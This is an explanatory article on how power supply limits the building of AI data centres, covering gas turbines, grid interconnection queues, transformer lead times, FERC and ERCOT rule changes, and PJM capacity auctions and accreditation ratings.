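# Gas turbines, grid capacity and the limits on building AI data centres

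## What an AI data centre needs from a power system

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. Hundreds of thousands of these chips work together, and they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The largest sites, most of which are in the United States, can draw about as much electricity as a large city. Companies can build one in one to two years, but power plants, transmission lines and large gas turbines usually take longer, so electricity supply affects where and how soon companies can add computing capacity.

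### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity or a plant produces it. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws a constant 1 GW uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) in an hour and 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year. That is close to Seattle's yearly consumption, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts at about 9 TWh.

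Fuel use and emissions depend on how much energy a data centre uses, while the size of the plant, line and transformer depends mainly on the most power the site might draw at one moment. Confusing the two can make comparisons with homes look contradictory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates 1 GW with around a million US homes, while Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) equates 1.2 GW with 313,000 homes at peak load. The figures are compatible because a home that averages about 1 kilowatt over the year draws several times as much when the air conditioning and oven are both on.

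*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centres of every kind used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average of about 22 GW. Operators request more grid capacity than their data centres use, because they need spare equipment and have to take some of it out of service for maintenance. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50% of requested capacity, which would make the requested capacity about 44 GW. They warn that the 50% figure is poorly documented, so any conversion from yearly use to requested capacity is rough.

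### Where the power goes inside a site

IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, usually averaged over a year. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. Whoever builds the power supply needs the PUE at its highest, typically on a hot summer day when cooling draws the most power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large cloud services) and 1.4 for other operators, unless evidence from a particular site suggests otherwise.

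GPUs use only about 40% of an AI data centre's power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, worked this out from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 servers. A server draws 1.53 watts for each watt its GPUs draw, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and internal connections. Network switches and management computers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by a further 1.4, so the site needs 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs draw. Of every 100 MW supplied to the site, about 41 MW reaches the GPUs, 22 MW goes to the rest of the servers, 9 MW to other computing equipment and a little under 29 MW to everything else. With a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2 in place of 1.4, the GPU share would rise to about 48%.

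Cooling takes so much power because the chips sit very close together. A rack, which is a cabinet a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts when it holds 72 of Nvidia's GPUs, compared with about 10 for a rack in a conventional data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, pass the heat to a water loop, and release it outdoors through cooling towers or large refrigeration units. Racks are still getting denser, and the International Energy Agency expects that by 2027 a single one could have the peak demand of 65 households (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

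### From the generator to the rack

Generators produce electricity at between 2,300 and 24,000 volts, according to *How Transmission Works* (2024) by PJM, which runs the largest US grid. Next to the power plant, a step-up transformer raises the voltage to 100,000 volts or more. At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts that loss to a hundredth. A new plant therefore needs its own transformers and switchyard as well as generators.

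Transmission lines then carry the power over long distances. They form a network, so when one line fails, the others take up its load. Because the lines are connected, a large new user also changes the flows on lines far from its site. Someone has to check whether any of those lines would overload, and strengthen the ones that would. Interconnection is the set of studies, agreements and construction that connects a plant or a large user to the grid, and requests for it now wait in long queues.

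At the far end, a substation lowers the voltage again. It contains step-down transformers, circuit breakers, switches, meters and protective relays. Homes and small businesses get their power from shared substations, but a large data centre needs one close by. Epoch AI's researchers look for this substation in satellite images when they are trying to identify a site. Inside the fence, more transformers and cables carry the power to each building. Batteries cover the first moments of an outage, then diesel generators take over. Plans for one of the data centres that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 generators.

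### How a gas plant works

Natural gas is the usual fuel for new plants that serve AI data centres, since it is fairly cheap, available around the clock and quick to build for compared with other power sources. The simplest design, called a simple-cycle plant, is a gas turbine connected to a generator. A compressor draws in air, squeezes it and pushes it into a combustion chamber, where injectors add gas and the mixture burns at more than 2,000°F (about 1,100°C). The hot gas expands through rows of blades and spins a shaft that drives both the generator and the compressor. The exhaust is still very hot, and its heat is lost. The Department of Energy's *How Gas Turbine Power Plants Work* puts the efficiency at 20 to 35%, though newer machines do better.

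A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam in a boiler called a heat recovery steam generator. The steam drives a second turbine, which produces more electricity from the same fuel and raises efficiency to about 60%. To deliver 1 GW, a combined-cycle plant at 60% efficiency burns gas with a heat content of about 1.7 GW, while a simple-cycle plant at 35% needs nearly 2.9 GW. However, combined-cycle plants take longer to build. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that a large one takes about two years to build and test after the turbines arrive. Small simple-cycle units usually take two to four weeks to install.

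Gas turbines come in two main families. Heavy-duty turbines, typically 100 MW or more, are built for utility power plants. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines, typically of 25 to 60 MW, and some are compact enough to travel on a pair of lorries. Two designs from the US manufacturer GE Vernova, which produce about 34 and 57 MW, dominate the aeroderivative market. Supplying 1 GW with the smaller one takes about 30 machines, not counting spares.

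### Why supply must match demand, and why planners build for the peak

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generators must always produce as much as users draw. In North America, the large generators turn in step, at a frequency of 60 cycles per second. If demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, protective equipment disconnects customers and then plants, and the failure can spread within seconds. Pandey and colleagues cite the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as an example of what a mismatch between supply and demand can cause, although in that case rising voltage disconnected plants before supply fell short.

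Supply has to match demand even in the worst hour of the year. Demand is highest on a few hot afternoons or cold mornings, and planners size the system for those hours, so much of it is idle for the rest of the year. On the Texas grid, which set its demand record of 85.9 GW in August 2024, 42% of capacity went unused for half of that year, according to Works in Progress. Grid operators also study new connections by simulating the network at peak demand.

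A generator's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce under rated conditions. Its accredited capacity is the share of that output planners count on when supply is tightest. This is lower because solar farms produce nothing after sunset and gas plants sometimes break down or lose their fuel supply in a freeze. The reserve margin is the capacity held above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. Headroom is the accredited capacity left after covering the peak and the required reserves.

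A hypothetical region with an expected peak of 100 GW and a required reserve margin of 15% needs 115 GW of accredited capacity. If its plants have a nameplate capacity of 150 GW, of which planners accredit 118 GW, the region has 3 GW of headroom. New data centres that run around the clock could add only about 2.6 GW of demand, because each gigawatt they add to the peak also adds 0.15 GW to the required reserves. Half of the region's plants might still be idle on a mild spring night.

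### How large the demand is now

By the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. Epoch AI estimated this by adding up the rated power of all the AI chips sold by the five largest makers, then multiplying by 2.5 to cover the rest of the facility. The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a measurement, because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time and includes chips sold late in the year that owners had probably not yet installed.

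The largest single site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee second at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third at 824 MW. These figures are estimates, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With Epoch AI's default ratios, however, Colossus 2 would need more facility power than New Carlisle, at about 1,320 MW compared with 1,240 MW. Colossus 2 also has more computing capacity, because it gets more computation out of each watt.

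According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024 (roughly 2.3 times a year), and the record for computing capacity about every seven (roughly 3.3 times a year). The computing record has therefore grown about 40% a year relative to the power record, which matches the pace at which AI chips have become more energy-efficient. The power record may not keep growing this fast. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, but doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present size would require about 3,600 MW by then. Companies could still reach that level with sites on which they have not yet started work.

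### Build times side by side

Companies can build the data centre itself quickly. xAI, then a separate company and now SpaceX's AI division, brought the first 140 MW of its original Colossus site online in 122 days. Epoch AI found in November 2025 that sites on the way to 1 GW of facility power would take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach it from the start of construction. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

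Estimates of how long the power supply takes are harder to compare because they measure from different starting points. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor measures from a developer's first request to the day the utility can deliver the power, and cites an average US wait of four years from the property firm JLL, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The Dutch bank Rabobank gives a range of three to seven years for a grid connection. SEIA's *Speed to Deploy* lists average development times for power plants. SEIA, the US solar industry's trade association, uses the figures to promote solar, which it puts at 1.44 years. Its averages for gas plants probably also reflect turbines ordered before the present shortage. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report, gives current waits for equipment. For transmission lines, the IEA published a range for advanced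 economies in 2025, and Quartz (2026) gives a longer figure for the United States.

| Project or equipment | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 to 2 years | Rabobank |
| Simple-cycle gas plant | 2.6 years | SEIA |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 4 years | SEIA |
| Large transformer, order to delivery | 2 to 3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Grid connection, United States | 4 years on average | Electrical Contractor |
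| Gas turbine, order to delivery | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Transmission line | 4 to 8 years | IEA |
| Transmission line, United States | about 10 years | Quartz |

Lead time is the time between ordering equipment and receiving it. Turbines have long lead times mainly because manufacturers have a backlog of undelivered orders. Some buyers pay for a slot reservation, which holds a place in the production queue before they make a firm order.

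A company that clears land in December 2026 could have a finished data centre by the end of 2028. If it ordered a heavy-duty turbine on the same day, with a five-year lead time, the turbine would arrive in late 2031, and a combined-cycle plant built around it might not run until 2033. Many developers therefore turn to on-site power, also called behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the data centre and supplies it directly. The industry calls this bridge power when developers intend to use it only until a grid connection arrives.

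## Why a grid connection takes years

A developer that wants grid power for a data centre applies to the local utility, the company that owns the nearby lines and substations. The application includes the site, the number of megawatts needed and a schedule, in which demand usually rises in steps as buildings open. Many utilities also ask for a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land. The request then joins a queue.

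### From application to first power

Engineers at the utility, and often at the regional grid operator, add the new demand to a computer model of the network and simulate the hours when demand is highest. They also remove lines and transformers from the model one at a time, because the grid has to keep working when any one of them fails. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, supply an area whose demand peaks at 900 MW, and a developer asks for another 300 MW for a data centre. With both lines working, each would carry 600 MW at peak. If one failed, the other would have to carry 1,200 MW, which is 200 MW over its limit. The area therefore needs more transmission capacity before the data centre can run at full power, even though the existing lines normally carry less than half their capacity.

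The engineers then list the upgrades and estimate their cost. Some upgrades serve only the new customer, such as the substation at its gate, and the customer normally pays for those. Others strengthen shared parts of the network, and regulators have to decide how much of that cost other customers should pay. SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, wants to limit other customers' share to $500,000 per MW of new demand or $25 million, whichever is less, according to *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of proposals from the regional grid operators (RTOs and ISOs). The $25 million limit applies to any request above 50 MW, so other customers would pay at most $25,000 per MW for a 1 GW campus.

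After seeing the estimate, the developer can withdraw or pay for a more detailed study of the physical connection, which produces another quote. If the developer accepts that quote too, it signs an agreement and the utility starts the upgrades. Crews build the substation, install transformers and circuit breakers, and strengthen or add lines. The last step is energisation, when the utility tests the equipment and switches on the supply. In Texas, the grid operator has to approve this step for data centres of 75 MW or more.

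Most of these steps happen one after another. In PJM, studies take about two years, and a large transformer ordered afterwards takes two or three more, so even a fairly simple project can need four or five years. New transmission lines add more time. In northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that sites needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years.

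### The separate queue for power plants

Power plant developers wait in a different queue from data centres. In most of the country they apply to the regional grid operator, under rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. States regulate the service that utilities provide to data centres and other customers. The steps are similar, but for a power plant, engineers check where its output would flow instead of how power would reach a new user.

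According to Works in Progress, the median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. The median time from request to agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, so studies and negotiations probably took more than half of the wait. The plant capacity in every US grid's queue now exceeds that grid's peak demand.

The queue of power plants waiting to connect can delay a data centre even when its own request is moving quickly, because a utility short of generating capacity may not promise power until new plants connect. Studying plants and data centres separately can also lead to unnecessary upgrades. A plant and a data centre on neighbouring sites may together barely change the flows on distant lines, but engineers who study each one alone may call for new equipment for both.

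### Speculative requests and restudies

Developers withdrew 72% of the grid connection requests they had submitted since 2000. Works in Progress attributes this partly to developers who apply before they have a customer, and to others who submit the same project in several places to find out which connection would be cheapest or fastest. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the first study, when developers learned what the upgrades would cost.

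When a project withdraws from the queue, engineers may have to repeat their studies of the projects behind it. Those studies treat any new line the project needed as already built, but after the withdrawal nobody builds it. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Long waits and unpredictable bills also encourage developers to submit more speculative requests, which makes the queue longer.

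Developers in Texas have requested grid connections for far more data centres than are likely to be built. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, had 143.5 GW of data centres seeking connections in October 2025. By August 2026 its whole queue of large users held more than 1,800 projects totalling more than 474 GW, and about 90% of the projects were data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The total is over five times the grid's record demand of just over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

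ERCOT's sorting in September supports Gleeson. It conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and 158 projects totalling 127.9 GW in a second tier. It excluded another 373 projects from its first group study. These totalled 302.2 GW, about 61% of the capacity it sorted. But the top tier alone would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the current record if developers built all of it.

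### Transformers and circuit breakers

A developer who has signed an agreement still needs the equipment, and large transformers are slow to make. Manufacturers design them for a particular site's voltage and capacity, wind the coils largely by hand, and need a special grade of steel that few mills produce. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, puts the lead time for the step-up transformers that power plants use at three to four years, up from about 18 months in the past. A plant developer who signed an agreement after the median 34 months and only then ordered such a transformer would wait about six or seven years. Ordering earlier would save time, but the developer might buy a transformer and then not get a connection.

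Data centres need large step-down transformers, which also have long lead times, and high-voltage circuit breakers, which disconnect a line within a fraction of a second when something goes wrong. A substation needs both, so it cannot open until the last of this equipment arrives. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a developer, for example, 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment is not available sooner. They present this as a common pattern but do not name a project. They also argue strongly for on-site power, which is more attractive when utility dates are unreliable.

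Power plants in PJM now face their main obstacles after the connection studies are finished. About 57 GW of projects have completed the studies and have either signed an agreement or received an offer, but many may never run. Since 2020, projects totalling about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas plants, have ended after signing an agreement, mainly because of permit refusals, late equipment and failed financing. Faster studies would not have prevented the permitting problems or supply-chain delays that accounted for 29% and 23% of changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026.

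### Large loads that disconnect suddenly

Grid operators also have to plan for how data centres respond to faults on the network. On 22 July 2026 a wire came loose on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. Dominion's preliminary explanation is that a joint had overheated because its bolts were not tight enough. Protective equipment cut off the line within about a twentieth of a second, as it should. It then reconnected the line several times to check whether the fault had cleared, and each attempt caused another short circuit.

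Many data centres responded to these disturbances by switching to backup power. Dominion's preliminary timeline in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that 2,970 MW of demand left the grid 24 seconds after the first fault. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW left. PJM's measurements show a net fall of about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of its demand at that moment and roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

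Losing demand is dangerous for much the same reason as losing supply. When generators produce more than customers use, they speed up and the frequency rises, in this case to 60.092 cycles per second. The voltage rises too, partly because capacitor banks, which hold it up when demand is heavy, are still running. If it rises far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, as they did in Spain and Portugal in 2025. In Virginia some capacitor banks switched off automatically, operators adjusted other equipment, and PJM told power plants to produce less. Supply and demand were back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. Nobody reported a blackout, but according to McLaughlin's Reuters article, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (2026), sensors picked up the disturbance as far away as Chicago and people in northern Virginia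 noticed flickering lights.

Two earlier incidents in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW. The growth in the size of these incidents worries PJM because the equipment on the grid worked correctly in July. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. Operators use these settings because a voltage disturbance can damage or interrupt expensive computers. A commentary in POWER Magazine (2026) said that the switch to backup power was a success for the data centres but an uncoordinated loss of several gigawatts of demand for the grid.

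The likely remedy is a ride-through requirement, which would make sites stay connected through brief disturbances. Six days before the incident, FERC had ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's technical standards, to file its first enforceable standards for data centres and similar users by 31 December 2026. Wharton expects these to cover connection requirements and the data that owners must supply for computer models, and expects minimum ride-through levels to follow in 2027. PJM filed its own ride-through proposal in November. Developers will have to provide more detailed information before they connect, which may lengthen some studies, but changing the settings at hundreds of finished sites would be harder.

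### Grouping requests and charging for places

In a cluster study, engineers analyse a group of projects in one simulation instead of one after another. When one project withdraws, the results change less for the others, and the group shares the cost of a large upgrade that might have been too expensive for any one of them. FERC accepted PJM's reforms in November 2022, and PJM began moving to the new process in July 2023 (PJM, 2025). Works in Progress argues that backlogs have grown despite cluster studies because most queues still favour whoever applied first over whoever has the most valuable project.

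Deposits and take-or-pay terms, which charge customers for a minimum amount of power whether or not they use it, discourage developers from holding places they may not need. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new agreements with data centres around Columbus in March 2023, and by 2024 it had about 30 GW of requests. In July 2025 state regulators approved a tariff, or set of prices and terms, that requires new data centres above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell to about 13 GW. Some of the withdrawn requests may be real projects that moved to another utility, but a fall of more than half suggests that many developers were requesting power they did not expect to use.

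Technology companies objected that the Ohio tariff singled out data centres. These terms also favour companies that can raise a lot of money early. Switch, a data centre company, arranged a letter-of-credit facility worth several billion dollars in 2026 to back such commitments. Data centre companies also bear most of the risk. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that utilities often pay no penalty when they deliver the power late.

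### The federal rules

In October 2025 the US Energy Department asked FERC to consider nationwide rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. FERC opened a proceeding, docket RM26-4, and promised to act by the end of June 2026, as POWER Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reported. In comments to FERC, PJM (2025) warned that a uniform process would bring costs and delays and might slow studies of power plants. It also wanted local utilities to keep their role in the studies, because they own the equipment and know it best.

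On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing rules for large users or propose new ones. It did not issue a nationwide rule, arguing that the regions differ too much for a single solution. The orders did not change any tariff themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out, and they do not apply to ERCOT or to utilities outside the six regions. FERC left docket RM26-4 open, so it could still write a nationwide rule, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* (2026).

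The grid operators' answers arrived in November, and comment periods were still open at the start of December. Holland & Knight describe quite different plans:

| Grid operator | Main proposals for large users |
|---|---|
| PJM (Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | One 12-month study for loads and power plants together; three new types of service for users that can limit their demand |
| SPP (central plains) | Limit on the upgrade costs that other customers share; interruptible service for up to seven years while a user waits for a full connection |
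| NYISO (New York) | New procedures for users of 50 MW or more, with a choice of firm, interruptible or zero-withdrawal service |
| MISO (Midwest to Louisiana) | Standard cost recovery agreements, financial security and a public dashboard |
| CAISO (most of California) | Local utilities stay in charge; flexible connection as an interim option |
| ISO-NE (New England) | Users that want firm service must bring new power supply; exit fee for those that leave |

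It is still unclear how far FERC's authority extends, because states control retail service to data centres. In July 2026 PJM's board decided to propose cutting power during shortages to new large users that had not brought enough generating capacity. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

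### Faster studies in PJM

PJM has also created an expedited track for large power plants, which runs alongside the normal process. It takes up to ten requests a year, for new plants or for existing ones that can increase their output. *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) describes the track as temporary, and FERC has accepted it. The track could help a few big projects by giving them study results sooner, but they would still need turbines, transformers and permits. Works in Progress also objects to letting officials pick the projects for such tracks, since developers know more about local opposition and the chance of getting a permit than a scoring system can capture.

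PJM's larger proposal, Fast Energization, is the 12-month study in the table above. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), it would replace three full impact studies with two rounds of quick screening and one full study. PJM would also ask for money and proof of readiness earlier, to remove speculative projects before they affect other projects' results. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. A data centre that applied then would get its results in late 2028. If the utility ordered a transformer at that point, the data centre would have power in about 2030 or 2031.

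In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026), who works for an association of corporate electricity buyers, the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that this combined queue would slow both power plants and new customers. If the readiness requirements are too weak, speculative data centres could delay power plants that the region needs. If the requirements work, PJM could match plants with nearby users and avoid some upgrades.

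### Batch Zero in Texas

ERCOT's cluster study for large users is called Batch Zero. Studying hundreds of sites one at a time had become impractical because each new request could make earlier results out of date. ERCOT took a proposal for a faster approval process to the Public Utility Commission in June 2026. *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026, Texas Tribune) covers the plan.

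Batch Zero stopped on 3 August, before it had produced any results. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT also stopped approving the energisation of data centres of 75 MW or more. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no sign that either pause had ended. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings on 17 December (KEDT, 2026, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres. When projects are studied as a group, a single political or legal dispute can delay all of them, including those with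 land, money and customers.

Developers in Texas can also combine a grid connection with their own generators, which Batch Zero formally recognises. If such a site agrees to limit the power it withdraws from the grid, engineers have less demand to find room for. For example, a 1 GW data centre with 800 MW of its own generation might agree never to withdraw more than 200 MW, and might then need no new transmission line. But when its generators fail, it has to shut down computers almost at once or break the limit. PJM's proposed services for flexible users would similarly require customers to show that they can cut their demand within five minutes. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second.

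Under ERCOT's "connect and manage" approach, a power plant can start operating before the utility has finished the network upgrades, as long as it reduces its output when lines are full. ERCOT connects plants faster than any other US grid operator, and Works in Progress credits this approach for much of that speed. In the other organised markets, developers choose the slower, firm connection for 87% of requested capacity, because plants without one lose the payments for being available when supply is short. Plants without a firm connection produce cheap electricity for most of the year, but planners cannot count on them at peak demand, so they do little to make room for new data centres.

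### Auctioning places in the queue

Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in small fast-track clusters, which grid operators would run several times a year. Projects in the regular annual cluster would bid to join, and the highest bidders would receive their studies first. Developers would have little reason to bid for projects they doubted, and they would base their bids on private knowledge, such as whether the neighbours are likely to object.

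Regulators chose the first-come, first-served system in the early 2000s because they feared that utilities would favour their own plants over those of independent companies. In an auction, a rich company could outbid smaller rivals. Works in Progress replies that independents are now well established, with private developers behind 88% of the large power projects in progress. The objection to auctions is stronger for the load queue, where AI companies could probably outbid most factories and housing developments. Auctions would also not relieve the shortage of transformers and circuit breakers, although the operators could spend the money on transmission.

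## How much spare capacity the grid has, and what flexible demand would free

Even where the lines can carry the extra power, a region needs enough power plants to serve a new data centre in the tightest hours of the year. Headroom is the capacity left over in those hours:

headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves

The calculation is easiest to follow in PJM, which publishes the inputs because it buys capacity at auction. Power plant owners offer to be available for a delivery year, which starts in June, and PJM pays those it selects.

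### PJM's last two auctions

PJM forecast a peak of 164,579 MW for 2027/28 (Langbein, 2025, *27/28 BRA Results*). It wants 20% more nameplate capacity than that, and on average it accredits its plants at 77.2% of nameplate, so it needed accredited capacity of about 0.926 times the peak (1.20 × 0.772), or 152,400 MW. That figure covers both the peak and the reserves. It can be lower than the peak because PJM credits each plant with what one more plant of its type would add, which for many types is less than the existing plants contribute on average.

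The auction secured 134,478 MW. Utilities that opt out of it and supply their own customers committed another 11,299 MW. The total of 145,777 MW was 6,623 MW less than the 152,400 MW required, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). PJM later put the shortfall at 6,517 MW, after deducting the demand of customers who cut their use when prices rise.

PJM held a further auction in July 2026, for 2028/29, and fell short by slightly more:

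| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164,579 MW | 165,954 MW |
| Accredited capacity required | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Secured in the auction | 134,478 MW | 138,318 MW |
| Committed by utilities outside the auction | 11,299 MW | 10,864 MW |
| Shortfall | 6,517 MW | 6,831 MW |
| Reserve margin in the auction (target 20%) | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The amount secured rose by more than 3,700 MW, but PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) attributes only 525 MW to new plants and upgrades. Most of the rest came from higher accreditation ratings and from owners who offered capacity they had previously left out. The price reached the regulated cap in both auctions, and in July it was $325 per MW per day, compared with $28.92 for 2024/25. PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held July's only 23 months ahead, so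 developers had little time to build in response to the price. Removing the cap would not have closed the gap, because owners offered only about 1,280 MW at prices above it. PJM argues that the cap discourages investment, which would affect later auctions more than this one.

PJM sets its target so that it expects a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. PJM (2026) describes the result of missing the target as thinner reserves and more risk, though blackouts will not necessarily follow. PJM's next auction, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026.

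The shortfall also depends on forecast data centres, some of which may never be built. In PJM's 2025 forecast, data centres accounted for 30 GW of the 32 GW of peak growth between 2024 and 2030, The Vanguard USA reported. To cover the gap, PJM planned a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 MW of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until 28 February 2027, mainly to settle who should pay, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large new loads. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the bank Jefferies now think PJM might buy as little as 630 MW. If they are right, the lower forecasts will have removed most of the need for new plants.

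### What a plant counts for

PJM accredits plants by their effective load carrying capability (ELCC), using a method described in its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026). PJM simulates the grid under past weather and past patterns of plant failure, and adjusts demand until shortages occur on one day in ten years. It then adds a small amount of one technology and measures how much this reduces unserved energy, meaning the electricity that customers want but the grid cannot supply. It repeats the test with the same amount of perfect capacity, which never fails. The rating is the first reduction divided by the second. If 100 MW of perfect capacity would prevent 1,000 MWh of unserved energy and 100 MW of solar would prevent 70 MWh, solar gets a rating of 7%.

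The ratings for 2025/26 come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction*, and the later ones come from PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings*. Ratings after 2029/30 are only indicative because they depend on a forecast of which plants will open and close.

| Technology | 2025/26 | 2029/30 | 2030/31 | 2042/43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 79% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
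| Simple-cycle gas | 62% | 59% | 56% | 71% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 57% | 42% | 19% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 14% | 7% | 8% | 7% |

Solar panels in one region all produce at about the same time. The first ones help on summer afternoons, when air conditioning raises demand. Once there are enough to cover those afternoons, the remaining shortages happen after sunset or on winter mornings, when another solar farm would produce almost nothing. PJM's shortages now fall mostly in winter, so solar has little value there as accredited capacity, though it still saves fuel for much of the year.

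Batteries do less to lower peak demand as more are added, because they run out and the remaining peak lasts longer. Suppose the top gigawatt of a region's evening peak lasts three hours and the gigawatt below it lasts eight. A 1 GW battery that stores four hours of output can cover the top gigawatt completely. Adding a second identical battery brings total storage to 8 GWh. The top gigawatt uses 3 GWh of that, leaving 5 GWh to spread over eight hours, so the second battery lowers the peak by only about 0.6 GW.

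Long cold spells are harder still for batteries, because if demand stays high overnight, those that emptied on the first day cannot recharge for the second. PJM expects each additional battery to add less dependable capacity in the 2030s, as the grid gains short-duration batteries and loses conventional plants. Capacity ratings for ten-hour batteries hold up better, falling from 66% in 2030/31 to 47% in 2042/43.

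Gas plants do not get full credit because many fail together in cold weather. For 2029/30, PJM credits a simple-cycle turbine that can also burn oil with 76% of its capacity, compared with 59% for one that burns only gas, probably because stored oil lets it keep running when gas supplies fail. Adding 1 GW of accredited capacity in that year would take about 1.3 GW of combined-cycle plants, 1.8 GW of four-hour batteries or 14 GW of solar.

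These ratings apply only to PJM. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, accredits plants separately for each season. ERCOT has no capacity auction, and in some congested parts of Texas its planners now leave out solar when they calculate how much firm capacity an area needs, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

### Estimates for the whole country

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues made the same subtraction for each major US market. In June 2026 they concluded that national headroom was close to zero and would turn negative by 2027. They expect the country to add about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. They expect less than 10 GW a year of new gas capacity (nameplate) to open in 2026 and 2027, because too few plants are in an advanced stage of construction. They forecast that data centres alone will add 21 GW of demand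 in 2026, and factories and other users also need part of the new supply.

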